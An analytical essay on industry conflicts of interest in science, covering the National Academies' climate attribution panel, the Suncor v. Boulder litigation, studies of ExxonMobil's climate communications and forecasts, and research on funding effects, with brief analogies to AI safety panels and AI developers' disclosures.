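Pielke's first post was about two members of the panel. Merner worked for an advocacy group whose leaders had publicly supported climate litigation. The other member belonged to World Weather Attribution, a group of academics who publish rapid studies of individual disasters, and whose leader had also supported such litigation publicly. The panel's job was to judge how reliable such studies are. Pielke argued that people who produce evidence for lawsuits, or whose employers support those lawsuits, should not sit on the body that certifies the evidence. This principle is hard to fault, and anyone who thinks the IPCC's readers deserved to know which of its authors worked for Exxon already accepts most of it.

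The final membership also supports the argument. The biographies in the National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and their Impacts* show that Joyce Kimutai, a researcher with World Weather Attribution, also co-chairs a working group on climate litigation at Oxford. Lin had signed a court brief on whether lawsuits are a suitable way to handle climate disputes. Another member, Kevin Reed, had accepted a speaker's fee from the Environmental Law Institute, which runs a programme on climate science for judges. The Academies removed Merner, kept Kimutai and then appointed Lin, and it isn't obvious what rule would explain all three decisions. Argus obtained an agenda that included the question of how the study could "contribute to the application of attribution science" in litigation.

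Pielke's best evidence comes from a separate project. At the end of 2025 the Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, published a new edition of their manual on scientific evidence for judges, which included a chapter on climate science. Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, relies on emails that the House Judiciary Committee released that September. In December 2022 the Academies invited Michael Burger to write the chapter and suggested that he draw on a law review article he had co-written. Burger has a post at Sher Edling, the firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing oil companies. He disclosed his litigation work, and in March 2023 the Judicial Center told him that the overseeing committee thought it "inadvisable" for him to be an author. Two colleagues from his centre at Columbia University wrote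 the chapter, and Burger continued to contribute, in his own words, "behind the scenes". Pielke calculates that more than 40 percent of the text on event attribution came from the earlier article, either word for word or with light changes.

The emails came out through a partisan investigation, and the chapter did cite the article in a footnote. But if the exhibits are complete, the overseers identified a real conflict and their remedy failed. The Judicial Center withdrew the chapter in early 2026 under pressure from Republican state attorneys general. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports that in August, after President Trump threatened their funding, the Academies agreed to review how the chapter came about. *22 state AGs question National Academies' taxpayer funding* (Rosentreter, 2026) reports that 22 attorneys general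 then dismissed that review as a sham.

None of this involved the attribution panel, which had different members and a different task. The Academies said that they had followed their "normal, rigorous processes" for the panel, including peer review, and that they routinely discuss public comments on nominees. Hurrell said the members had concentrated on their assigned task despite outside criticism. He also disputed that researchers invented the field for use in court, saying that in his experience it grew from an effort to understand climate change and its effects. The legal interest shown in the agenda item was never secret, since the National Science Foundation had written in its public funding notice that the study "may inform legal and financial consequences".

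There is also the practical defence that people who have never carried out an attribution study are poorly placed to find the weak points in one, and that a small field has few experts without ties. Publishing the ties, as the Academies did for Lin and Reed, lets readers judge for themselves how much the ties matter. That defence doesn't explain why disclosure was enough for some members but not for Merner, who declined to comment.

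### What the panel concluded

To study a single event, researchers estimate how often weather that extreme should occur in today's climate and how often it would have occurred in a world without human emissions. If a heat wave has a 1-in-50 chance each year now and would have had a 1-in-500 chance without those emissions, climate change made it ten times as likely. The second number comes from models and statistics, so its reliability depends on how well the models simulate that kind of weather.

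The panel's confidence was highest for extreme heat and cold and for rain over large areas, and lowest for thunderstorms and tornadoes, which are too small for most global models to reproduce. Claims Journal's *Scientists Affirm Climate Change Fuels Extreme Weather* (2026) quotes the finding that human-caused changes have "a direct and well-understood impact" on extreme heat and rainfall. The panel called for common standards across the field, more studies that apply several methods to the same event, and periodic peer review of the groups that issue rapid results. It described impact attribution, which estimates the share of deaths or financial losses caused by climate change, as still emerging.

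The National Academies report made no recommendation on how courts should use its findings. Politico's *New climate report adds fuel to billion-dollar legal fight* (2026) quotes Doug Kysar of Yale Law School, who thought the report "might matter in litigation" mainly because it underscores the rigour of existing findings. Pielke saw the report as a sign of "slipping scientific rigor". The House committee wrote that it would consider "all appropriate oversight tools" to get the records it wanted, which Politico took as a threat of subpoenas.

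The panel ranked whole classes of disaster as hard to attribute and told the rapid-study groups that they need more review. A panel that wanted to help plaintiffs would have had little reason to do either, which is some evidence against bias in the result, though the panel could still have treated the stronger cases too generously. The critics' published complaints were mostly about who sat on the panel and what those members had said elsewhere.

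### How conflict rules help both a panel and its opponents

The attack in 1996 began after the authors had finished, so it could damage the chapter's reputation but not change its text. In 2024 the criticism began on the day the panel first met, and within two months the panel had lost two members. The timing suggests that the Energy in Depth post prompted Merner's removal the same day, but the Academies had known of Pielke's objection since November and may have been deciding already. Either way, opponents can use a rule meant to protect a panel's credibility to change its membership, and they need only find a real tie to do so. If the panel keeps the member, they can cite the tie against the report, and if it drops the member, they can present the removal as an admission.

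Having no conflict rules would be worse, as the judges' manual shows. The weakness in both episodes was that the institution's rules were vague. The IPCC had not said when a chapter was final, and the Academies have not made clear which ties disqualify someone and which only need disclosure. Bad-faith critics can exploit such gaps, and honest critics can reasonably complain about them.

A panel judging the safety of an advanced AI model would be open to the same pressure, though different parties would benefit. Some of the best-informed candidates would have worked for developers, and some of the people who have studied the dangers most closely would have signed public calls for restrictions. A developer that wanted reassuring findings could object to the second group on accurate grounds. An equally effective objection to the first group would require someone who could afford the research.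 Rules that treat both groups equally could therefore produce a lopsided panel, even if nobody lied. This is an inference about AI from the climate case, which shows only that such pressure can cause a panel to lose members.

### From denying the cause to contesting responsibility

Event attribution draws this much attention because fossil-fuel companies have changed their argument. Walker-Crawford (2026), in *Save the climate but don't blame us*, analysed the scientific disputes in major climate lawsuits and found that the companies no longer deny in court that humans are changing the climate. They now argue that climate science cannot establish their legal responsibility. Walker-Crawford sorts their arguments into three kinds: building a rival account from the evidence, challenging the quality of the plaintiffs' scientific claims, and questioning the integrity of research that would hurt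 them. Pielke's objection to the panel resembles the third kind, although he made it outside court.

Multnomah County in Oregon is suing over a dozen fossil-fuel companies for more than $51 billion after a heat wave in June 2021 killed 69 people. It cites a study that found the heat would have been "virtually impossible" without climate pollution. To win on the merits, the county has to connect emissions to warming, warming to that heat wave, the heat wave to the county's losses, and some share of the losses to each defendant. A company can concede the first link, which the IPCC calls unequivocal, and contest the others.

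Contesting the later links is not automatically manufactured doubt, because they are less certain. The panel's gradings now provide a standard with a known date for the second link, much as the IPCC's five statements do for the first. A defence lawyer who says that science can't yet tie a particular tornado to emissions agrees with the Academies, but saying the same about extreme heat in general contradicts them.

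*The Evidentiary Admissibility of Extreme Weather Event Attribution Opinions* (Wickersham and Matusovsky, 2025), by two lawyers at the firm Alston & Bird, argues for keeping such evidence from juries altogether. In federal courts and most state courts, a judge must first decide whether an expert's method is reliable, under a standard named after the 1993 Supreme Court case Daubert. The judge considers whether the method is testable, how often it errs, what standards govern it, whether it has been peer reviewed, and how widely specialists accept it. About fifteen states still use an older test of general acceptance. Since 2023 the federal rule has explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements.

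The two lawyers focus on World Weather Attribution's method. They argue that its researchers use subjective judgement to combine results into an "overarching message", that the calculations lean towards finding a human contribution, and that nobody can measure an error rate because nobody can rerun the weather without emissions. They compare the field to bite-mark analysis and other forensic techniques that courts admitted for decades before anyone validated them.

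Part of this criticism overlaps with the panel's recommendations on common standards and peer review. The point about error rates is harder to answer, because although a result is more robust when several methods agree on one event, the methods could still share a mistake. But the new report favours the plaintiffs on general acceptance, which is presumably why both sides cared so much about the panel's reputation. The lawyers' comparison with forensic science also depends on the Academies' authority, since its main source is a 2009 report by a committee of the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm.

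Michael Gerrard, who directs Columbia's climate law centre, told a conference in June 2026 that attribution science had so far not been a factor in the suits against the industry, most of which had stalled on procedural issues.

### *Suncor v. Boulder*

The US Supreme Court is now considering the largest procedural question, but not the science. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor and ExxonMobil in 2018, arguing that the companies had played down the risks of climate change for years despite their own research. The companies lost in Colorado's courts and appealed. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices agreed in February 2026 to decide whether federal law blocks such state-law claims, and added a question about whether they have jurisdiction yet.

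The Court heard the case on 5 October. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) reported that a majority was sceptical of Boulder's position, while ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) described the Court as split and looking for consensus. Justice Kavanaugh said earlier rulings made it "crystal clear" that pollution across state lines is a federal matter. Chief Justice Roberts expected a Boulder victory to lead to similar lawsuits from every state, but noted that courts have long heard claims over harm caused in one state and suffered in another.

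Justice Kagan asked whether federal law should also have blocked the suits over tobacco and opioids, if climate was "chapter three". The companies' lawyer replied that those cases involved more specific harms and no air or water pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency had disclaimed its authority over greenhouse gases earlier in the year, and Justice Gorsuch wondered whether that meant "nobody can sue at all".

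*Supreme Court weighs local governments' climate change lawsuits* (Whitehurst and Daly, 2026) reports that Justice Jackson seemed to favour dismissing the case for now on the jurisdiction question, which would not change the status of the state suits. Justice Alito withdrew from the case without explanation. Inside Climate News' *Supreme Court to Decide Key Issue* had reported that he owned shares in several fossil-fuel companies, and that justices largely decide for themselves whether a conflict requires recusal. With eight justices left, a tie on the main question would let the Colorado ruling stand.

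The Court will probably rule by the end of June 2027. A win for the companies could end dozens of similar suits before any jury hears evidence on attribution. The industry's allies are also seeking the same result through legislation. At least five Republican-led states have passed laws that shield fossil-fuel companies from liability for climate damage, and members of Congress have introduced a national version.

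## Measured gaps between what Exxon knew and what it told the public

Researchers have tried to measure the gap that Boulder alleges between ExxonMobil's own research and its public statements in two academic studies. One compares what the company wrote for different audiences, and the other compares its scientists' temperature forecasts with the temperatures later observed.

Both studies grew out of a dispute in 2015, when journalists published internal Exxon memos about global warming. ExxonMobil accused the reporters of cherry-picking. It posted a set of internal documents and a list of its scientists' publications, and told the public to "read all of these documents and make up your own mind".

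### Sorting 187 documents by audience

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) gathered 187 documents and sorted them by how easily the public could see them: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as speeches and conference papers, and 36 "advertorials", which are paid advertisements written like opinion columns. The advertorials ran in The New York Times between 1989 and 2004.

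The two researchers looked in each document for passages that acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and human-caused. They labeled a document "Acknowledge" if it had only acknowledging passages, "Doubt" if it had only doubting ones, and "Acknowledge and Doubt" if it had both. Acknowledgment could be implicit. For example, a paper on storing carbon dioxide in the ocean could count because it took for granted that emissions cause warming. They also coded whether documents treated warming as serious and as solvable.

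Some doubt was honest, so the researchers excused doubt about whether the planet was warming in anything published up to 1990, and doubt about the human role in anything published up to 1995. They took those as the years in which the IPCC first reached each conclusion. The cut-offs are fairly generous to the company, since the IPCC tends to lag behind the evidence.

One author coded all the documents. To check the coding, both authors separately coded a random sample of 36 documents and assigned the same overall position to 89% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85.

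| Category | Documents | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Expressed only doubt, after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% | At most 5% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% | 17% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 81% |

The percentages cover only documents that took a position, which retellings tend to omit. Columbia Journalism Review's *Exxon's snake oil*, for instance, gives the 81% as a share of all the company's advertorials in the Times from 1977 to 2014.

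The 80% for internal documents depends heavily on the filter. Without it, 61% of those that took a position both acknowledged and doubted climate change, 22% only doubted it, and 17% only acknowledged it. A typical example is a 1982 Exxon briefing, which stated that there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming" but estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3°C to 3.1°C. Exxon's scientists expected warming but had not yet seen it, which was a reasonable view in 1982. The advertorials repeated the uncertainty but mostly left out the forecast.

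In 1997, the year of the Kyoto negotiations, nine advertorials promoted doubt. Another, in 2000, reproduced a real temperature reconstruction from the Sargasso Sea under the title "Unsettled Science". Lloyd Keigwin, who had produced the data, called this use "very misleading" because one patch of the Atlantic doesn't represent the planet. Supran and Oreskes estimate from citation counts that a typical company paper had tens to hundreds of readers, while the Times reached millions.

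All but two of the internal documents predate the IPCC's first report in 1990, whereas the advertorials began in 1989, which weakens the comparison. The peer-reviewed papers don't have this problem. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes cite three papers from 2004 in which company scientists treated carbon dioxide as a driver of climate change. That year, ExxonMobil told readers in an advertorial that scientific uncertainties still prevented "objective, quantitative determinations" of the human role.

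The company's own publication list includes Chapter 8 of the IPCC's 1995 assessment because Exxon scientist Haroon Kheshgi was a contributing author. The Global Climate Coalition attacked that same chapter.

### Checking Exxon's forecasts against observations

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined the graphs in the documents rather than the words. They found 16 temperature projections in 12 documents: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, mostly with academic co-authors, and took the other four from outside research. One of those four is the IPCC's 2001 projection, which is included because Kheshgi co-wrote the summary that contained it.

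Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Eighteen academic and government projections published between 1970 and 2007 averaged 0.19°C. A projection counted as accurate in the study if it did not differ significantly from the observed trend at the 95% confidence level. Ten of the 16 projections, or 63%, met this test. The highest figure, 83%, comes from counting each graph or table once instead of counting each emissions scenario, which gives 10 out of 12.

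A vague forecast passes such a test more easily than a precise one, so the researchers also calculated skill scores, which compare a forecast's error with the error of assuming no change. Suppose a model predicts warming of 0.25°C per decade and the world warms by 0.20°C. A forecast of no warming would have missed by 0.20°C. The model missed by 0.05°C, a quarter as much, so it scores 75%. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below zero.

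Comparing temperatures over time is a slightly unfair test of a climate model, because the result partly depends on the modeller's guess about how much carbon dioxide people will emit. The study therefore also compared warming with forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. A model with the right physics but too high an estimate of emissions will overshoot on the first comparison and do well on the second.

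| Projection | Skill against time | Skill against forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Exxon briefing, 1982 | 82% | 37% |
| Hoffert and Flannery, 1985, central scenario | 99% | 89% |
| Hoffert and Flannery, 1985, high-emissions scenario | 28% | 92% |
| Average of all 16 | 67% | 67% |
| Average of the 12 that company scientists modelled | 72% | 75% |
| Average of 18 academic and government projections | 69% | 69% |

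The high-emissions scenario got the emissions wrong but the physics nearly right, which shows why the second column is useful. (Flannery is the Exxon scientist who later became an IPCC lead author.) For comparison, the projections that James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% against time. The earliest Exxon projection, from 1977, predicted too much warming and scored −49% against forcing.

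### A worked example: 450 versus 600 parts per million

In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, said that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, because "the models simply are not that good". The 1982 briefing contained an answer, which was 1.3°C of extra warming. The study's formula for carbon dioxide forcing makes it possible to check what that answer assumed:

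ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C₂ / C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the starting and final concentrations, and ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 450 to 600 gives 5.35 × ln(600/450), or about 1.54 watts per square metre. A doubling from any starting point gives 5.35 × ln(2), or about 3.7. Multiplying the briefing's 1.3°C by 3.7 and dividing by 1.54 gives about 3.1°C of warming per doubling.

That is the top of the briefing's range for a doubling. At the bottom of the range, 1.3°C per doubling, the same calculation gives a difference of only about 0.5°C between 450 and 600. Exxon's scientists could therefore have told Tillerson's predecessors in 1982 that the difference would be between 0.5°C and 1.3°C. Tillerson had a point about precision, but even the low estimate meant more warming at 600 than at 450.

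The high figure probably also explains the briefing's odd pair of scores. Its model responded too strongly to forcing, and its projections came close to the observed temperatures partly because the assumed forcing was too low. The 82% therefore partly reflects luck, which is poor evidence of what the company knew.

Exxon's warming projections had an uncertainty of ±21%, compared with ±16% for those of academic scientists at the time. Company scientists never suggested that human-caused warming would not occur. In 11 documents from 1979 to 1985, they also estimated when it would become detectable, and the median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced a "discernible human influence" on climate in 1995, at the early end of that range.

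The 2023 study is weaker on what the company told the public, because it compares these forecasts with selected statements by executives and allies instead of a full sample. The evidence that the company's public message was systematically different still comes mainly from the advertorials.

### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil called the 2017 study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said that activists had paid for and written it. The company also said the authors had admitted they were wrong to accuse it of hiding its research. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) replied that they had never made that accusation. The study concludes that the company contributed to climate science and did not suppress it.

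Vijay Swarup, the company's vice president of research and development, made more specific criticisms in the same journal three years later. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020), Swarup objected that the study used Mobil's advertisements as evidence of inconsistency with Exxon's research. The two were separate companies until 1999. The objection was serious because almost all the internal documents came from Exxon, while the advertorials before the merger were Mobil's and so couldn't show Exxon contradicting itself.

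The addendum answers much of this criticism. From 2000 to 2004, the merged company ran 16 advertorials on the cause of warming, and 12 of them (75%) expressed doubt. Mobil also had access to the mainstream science. It gave Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty laboratory $25,000 a year for work on a model of the oceans' role in climate, and it employed Lenny Bernstein, whose 1995 primer rejected the contrarian theories. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) cites a 1983 Mobil status report that put the possible warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.7°C to 3.3°C and warned that restrictions on fossil fuels might follow. The evidence on Mobil is thinner than that on Exxon, but it's enough to show that Mobil knew of the mainstream view when it ran its advertisements.

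Swarup also complained that the study covered less than 3% of the available advertorials, and that the environmental group Greenpeace had picked them. Supran and Oreskes replied that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change. They then searched the newspaper's archive themselves and reviewed 1,448 advertisements. For 1989 to 2004, the larger sample lowered the share expressing doubt about human-caused warming from 81% to 72%. Across all years the share was 51%, with 38% acknowledging human-caused warming, mainly because the company changed its tone after 2004. Even then, 14 of the 15 acknowledging advertorials only implied the point by discussing how to cut emissions. Supran and Oreskes say the new data strengthened their conclusion, and the larger sample does make the gap more certain, though also smaller.

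The criticism of the coding came from Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University whom ExxonMobil hired to review the study. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* quotes her view that coders should not know what a study is trying to find. In this study, the investigators did the coding themselves, and Oreskes had tweeted in 2015 that "of course" Exxon had deliberately misled the public. Neuendorf also argued that an analysis of texts can't establish how they affected readers.

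The authors replied that ExxonMobil had paid for the review, that no peer-reviewed journal had published it, and that Swarup had cited it without mentioning the payment. These points affect how far to trust Neuendorf, but they don't answer the criticism. Two people who start with the same opinion can agree 89% of the time and still share a bias. In the addendum, eight research assistants screened most of the advertisements for relevance, but the authors again decided what position each advertisement took.

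On the other hand, Supran and Oreskes published quotations to support their codings, and they report that ExxonMobil has not disputed any of them. Bias would have had to distort many coding decisions to produce a difference between 2% and 72%. A team with no stake in the dispute could settle whether bias affected the result by recoding the documents blind.

In their 2023 paper, Supran and Oreskes declared that they had briefed lawyers and co-written court briefs in climate lawsuits without pay, and that Oreskes had once been a paid consultant to the law firm Sher Edling. They said the firm had no role in the research. Anyone who thought Michael Burger's post at Sher Edling was a problem for the judges' manual has the same reason to be wary here, though in this case Supran and Oreskes disclosed the tie and put their data and code online. The lawsuits give them more reason to insist that Exxon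 "misled" the public than to misread its graphs.

ExxonMobil has said less about the forecasts. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the company had not addressed the specifics of the paper, and that a spokesman complained of critics recasting "well intended, internal policy debates" as disinformation. The company told Scientific American that its scientists were keeping pace with evolving research. That is close to what the study found, so the remaining disagreement is about what the company told the public. Misleading newspaper readers is not necessarily illegal, and the study offers no opinion on whether ExxonMobil broke the law. New York State sued the company, accusing it of defrauding investors about climate risk, and ExxonMobil won at trial.

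### What the same test would need for AI developers

The comparison requires dated records of what a company expected internally, what it said in public, and what then happened. AI developers' public statements are easy to collect. They include launch announcements, testimony, interviews and system cards (reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards).

Before a release, an AI developer's staff may forecast how often a model will help with something dangerous or how long its safeguards will hold, but outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish. Getting a fuller set of forecasts would require a disclosure law, a leak, or court discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Lawsuits over AI safety claims might eventually produce some. A voluntary release would be less useful because the company could leave out unfavorable forecasts.

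Some later observations of AI systems are available, because outside researchers test released models, and journalists and courts record some of the harm. The 2023 study could check Exxon's forecasts against five temperature records that all measured the same quantity, but AI safety has no equivalent. Some of the best evidence, such as logs of how a model behaved with millions of users, belongs to the developer, who would also have to disclose it. Developers can change a model after release, so an accurate internal warning may lead to a fix and then look like a false alarm.

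Researchers could start a version of this test on AI developers without a court order. Most of the documents in the 2017 study were already public, and its sharpest contrast was between Exxon's scientific papers and its advertisements. AI developers publish technical papers too, and independent researchers could compare the risks described in them with each company's marketing from the same months.

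## Statistical studies of who pays and what the research finds

Records like Exxon's are rare, and people outside a company write much of the research on its products. To find out whether industry money biases that research, analysts usually sort a large set of published studies by funder and compare the conclusions. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts hundreds of such comparisons in medicine since the mid-1990s. Medicine suits the method because most trial reports name their funders, and trials of similar drugs are alike enough to pool.

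### Second-hand smoke and drug trials

One of the largest funding effects on record comes from tobacco. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and 29 of these were by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, meaning they had taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored. After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero found that a tie multiplied the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion by 88. Nothing else they measured predicted the conclusion. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 16 to 477, presumably because very few authors with ties concluded that passive smoking was harmful, but even a factor of 16 is a very large effect.

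The two assessors who rated the articles' quality did not know the hypotheses or who had written each article. ExxonMobil's reviewer found that the study of the company's advertisements lacked similar blinding. One weakness of the sample is that some of the articles came from a database of symposium proceedings. Tobacco companies sponsored symposia and had good reason to invite speakers who already agreed with them.

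The effect in drug research is much smaller. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies, spanning more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as the rest (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of independent trials favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of company-sponsored trials did. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference there.

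The sponsored trials did as well as the others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding, so lower quality on the usual measures could not explain the gap.

### Null results, and odds that sound like probabilities

The evidence from nutrition research is less certain. *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016) pooled eight reports covering 340 studies and found that studies sponsored by the food industry were 1.31 times as likely as other studies to reach a favourable conclusion. The confidence interval, 0.99 to 1.72, includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate is almost the same as the one for drugs, but the nutrition data are too limited to establish or rule out an effect of that size.

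*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of probiotics and similar additives in infant formula, also found no significant link. The table below gives its counts and those from four other comparisons. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) sorted 500 studies of meat and health. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 papers on milk, juice and soft drinks. The counts for the experiments among them come from a commentary, *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007). *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* covers reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight, and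 *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers prominent trials with at least some company funding.

| Subject | What the count measures | With the industry tie | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat and health | Favourable conclusion | 54 of 78 (69%) | No tie: 28 of 323 (9%) |
| Sweetened drinks and weight | Favourable conclusion | 18 of 22 (82%) | No conflict of interest: 4 of 9 (44%) |
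| Experiments on milk, juice and soft drinks | No unfavourable outcome | 16 of 16 (100%) | Mixed or no industry money: 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Additives in infant formula | Positive conclusion | 32 of 40 (80%) | Non-industry money: 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Most-cited clinical trials | Result favours the sponsor | 279 of 303 (92%), industry money only | Industry and other money: 85 of 106 (80%) |

In the formula trials, the rates of 80% and 64% give a ratio of 1.26, nearly identical to Cochrane's figure. With only 11 trials in the comparison group, an effect of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The same may be true of surgery, where *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports five studies that found a funding effect and six that did not. The literature on the funding effect could also have its own publication bias, since a paper that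 finds industry bias in research is more interesting than one that doesn't.

In their meat study, Teimouri and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 16.4 and describe studies with industry ties as 16 times more likely to reach favourable conclusions. This is misleading because odds are the number of favourable studies divided by the number of others, and a ratio of odds can be far larger than a ratio of probabilities. In the raw counts, studies with ties were about eight times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. That is still a very large gap, and the reviewers classified each conclusion before they knew about the ties. The 88 for second-hand smoke is also an odds ratio, so it is not directly comparable with Cochrane's 1.27.

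All of these figures describe associations. A drug company may pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising, in which case its trials would succeed more often even without bias. That explanation works less well for reviews of existing research. Four of the sweetener reviews by authors with conflicts of interest reached unfavourable conclusions, and competitors of the sweetener industry had funded all four.

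### Five ways money could produce the difference

A funder can influence research before anyone collects data, by choosing the question. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40% of the food-industry projects in one sample looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health, and 10% looked at highly processed food. Inactivity does harm people, so these projects may all have been sound, but they leave readers knowing more about exercise than about the sponsors' products.

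Funders can also influence results through study design. A 2006 overview of clinical trials found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug, rather than with a competitor's drug that might have performed better. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta, the owner of Facebook, whose researchers accepted a lenient 10% significance threshold when they measured benefits to users' well-being. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, which Meta ran with outside academics, used stricter corrections for testing many outcomes at once. In one, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 1.5% before correction and 7.6% after it, so the study reported no significant effect, though the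 result would have passed the threshold used for benefits. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, but doing so for harms and not for benefits is a problem.

Authors can also interpret the same results more or less favourably. In Cochrane's pooled data, conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others (a ratio of 0.83). Five of the sweetener reviews reached a favourable conclusion despite unfavourable results, and all five had authors with conflicts of interest. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes a tobacco-funded review whose conclusions changed. This mattered because estimates of the risk to infants from second-hand smoke overlap considerably with those for sleeping face down, which parents now know to avoid.

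Non-publication is harder to measure. Cochrane found no difference in selective reporting of outcomes within trials, but comparing published trials leaves out those that were never published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that they know of no published Facebook research on attempts to curb hate speech or misinformation that failed or made things worse. Facebook has fought hate speech since its early days, so some of its attempts have presumably failed. If so, publishing only the successes is selective disclosure.

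Finally, a funder can choose researchers who already agree with it. Suppose half of the scientists who study a chatbot's effect on mood run week-long experiments, and the other half follow users for years. Both groups have honest reasons for their methods, since short experiments are better at isolating causes and long studies can detect harm that builds up slowly. If the harm does build up slowly, the short experiments will mostly miss it. A company that funds only the short experiments doesn't have to ask anyone to change a result. Its grantees publish more, train more students and win more promotions, and after some years most published studies show little harm.

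Nobody in this example has lied, and the company's staff may even believe that they are backing the most rigorous work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the process "industrial selection", and philosophers of science have built formal models of it. This kind of bias is hard to prevent because someone inspecting any single paper would find nothing wrong. Rules that force companies to publish every study would reduce selective disclosure but would not affect industrial selection.

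### Money and messages in the climate campaign

The best-known statistical work on climate funding covers advocacy groups and think tanks, not research papers. Brulle compiled annual funding figures from 2003 to 2010 for American organisations that opposed action on climate change. He could not identify the source of about 75% of their income. Donors Trust, a foundation that passes on money without naming the donors, came to supply about a quarter of the foundation money he could trace. The organisations' income ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, but many of them also campaign on other subjects, so their income does not measure spending on climate denial.

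Brulle's data show who paid whom, as far as public records reveal. The sociologist Justin Farrell also studied the messages, using computer analysis to compare what organisations with and without corporate funding wrote about climate change. *Ideological biases in social sharing of online information about climate change* reports his finding that many climate-sceptic organisations shared sources of funding. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* reports that corporate funding was also associated with particular climate topics in the think tanks' output. The paper also describes an attempt to link individual donors to specific claims by matching Brulle's funding records to its own collection of think-tank texts. Gaps in the records left 14 observations, too few to support much of a conclusion.

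Neither Brulle nor Farrell can show that a donation changed what an organisation said, because a company that wants to spread doubt would give to groups that already express it. This hardly matters for a campaign, since the money amplifies the message either way. But their findings are not evidence of a funding effect in climate science itself, because neither compared the conclusions of industry-funded and independent climate research.

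The untraceable 75% would also weaken any such comparison. In the meat study, 69% of the papers with industry ties were favourable, compared with 9% of those without ties and 23% of the 99 papers whose ties were unclear or undeclared. Some of those 99 probably had undeclared industry backing, so counting them all as independent would have understated the gap between papers with and without ties.

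### Industry ties in AI and social media research

Studies of technology research have mostly measured how common industry ties are. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry and checked the funding of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding could be established, 77 (52%) had at some point received grants or awards from a large technology company. The other 118 had not published enough information, so the share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29% to 73%.

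The figure was 58% both for professors who had written on AI ethics (19 of 33) and for AI researchers in general (48 of 83). Companies were apparently funding AI as a whole rather than trying to win over critics in particular. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies intended to influence academia. They argue that the money distorts research whatever its purpose, but their counts don't test this claim.

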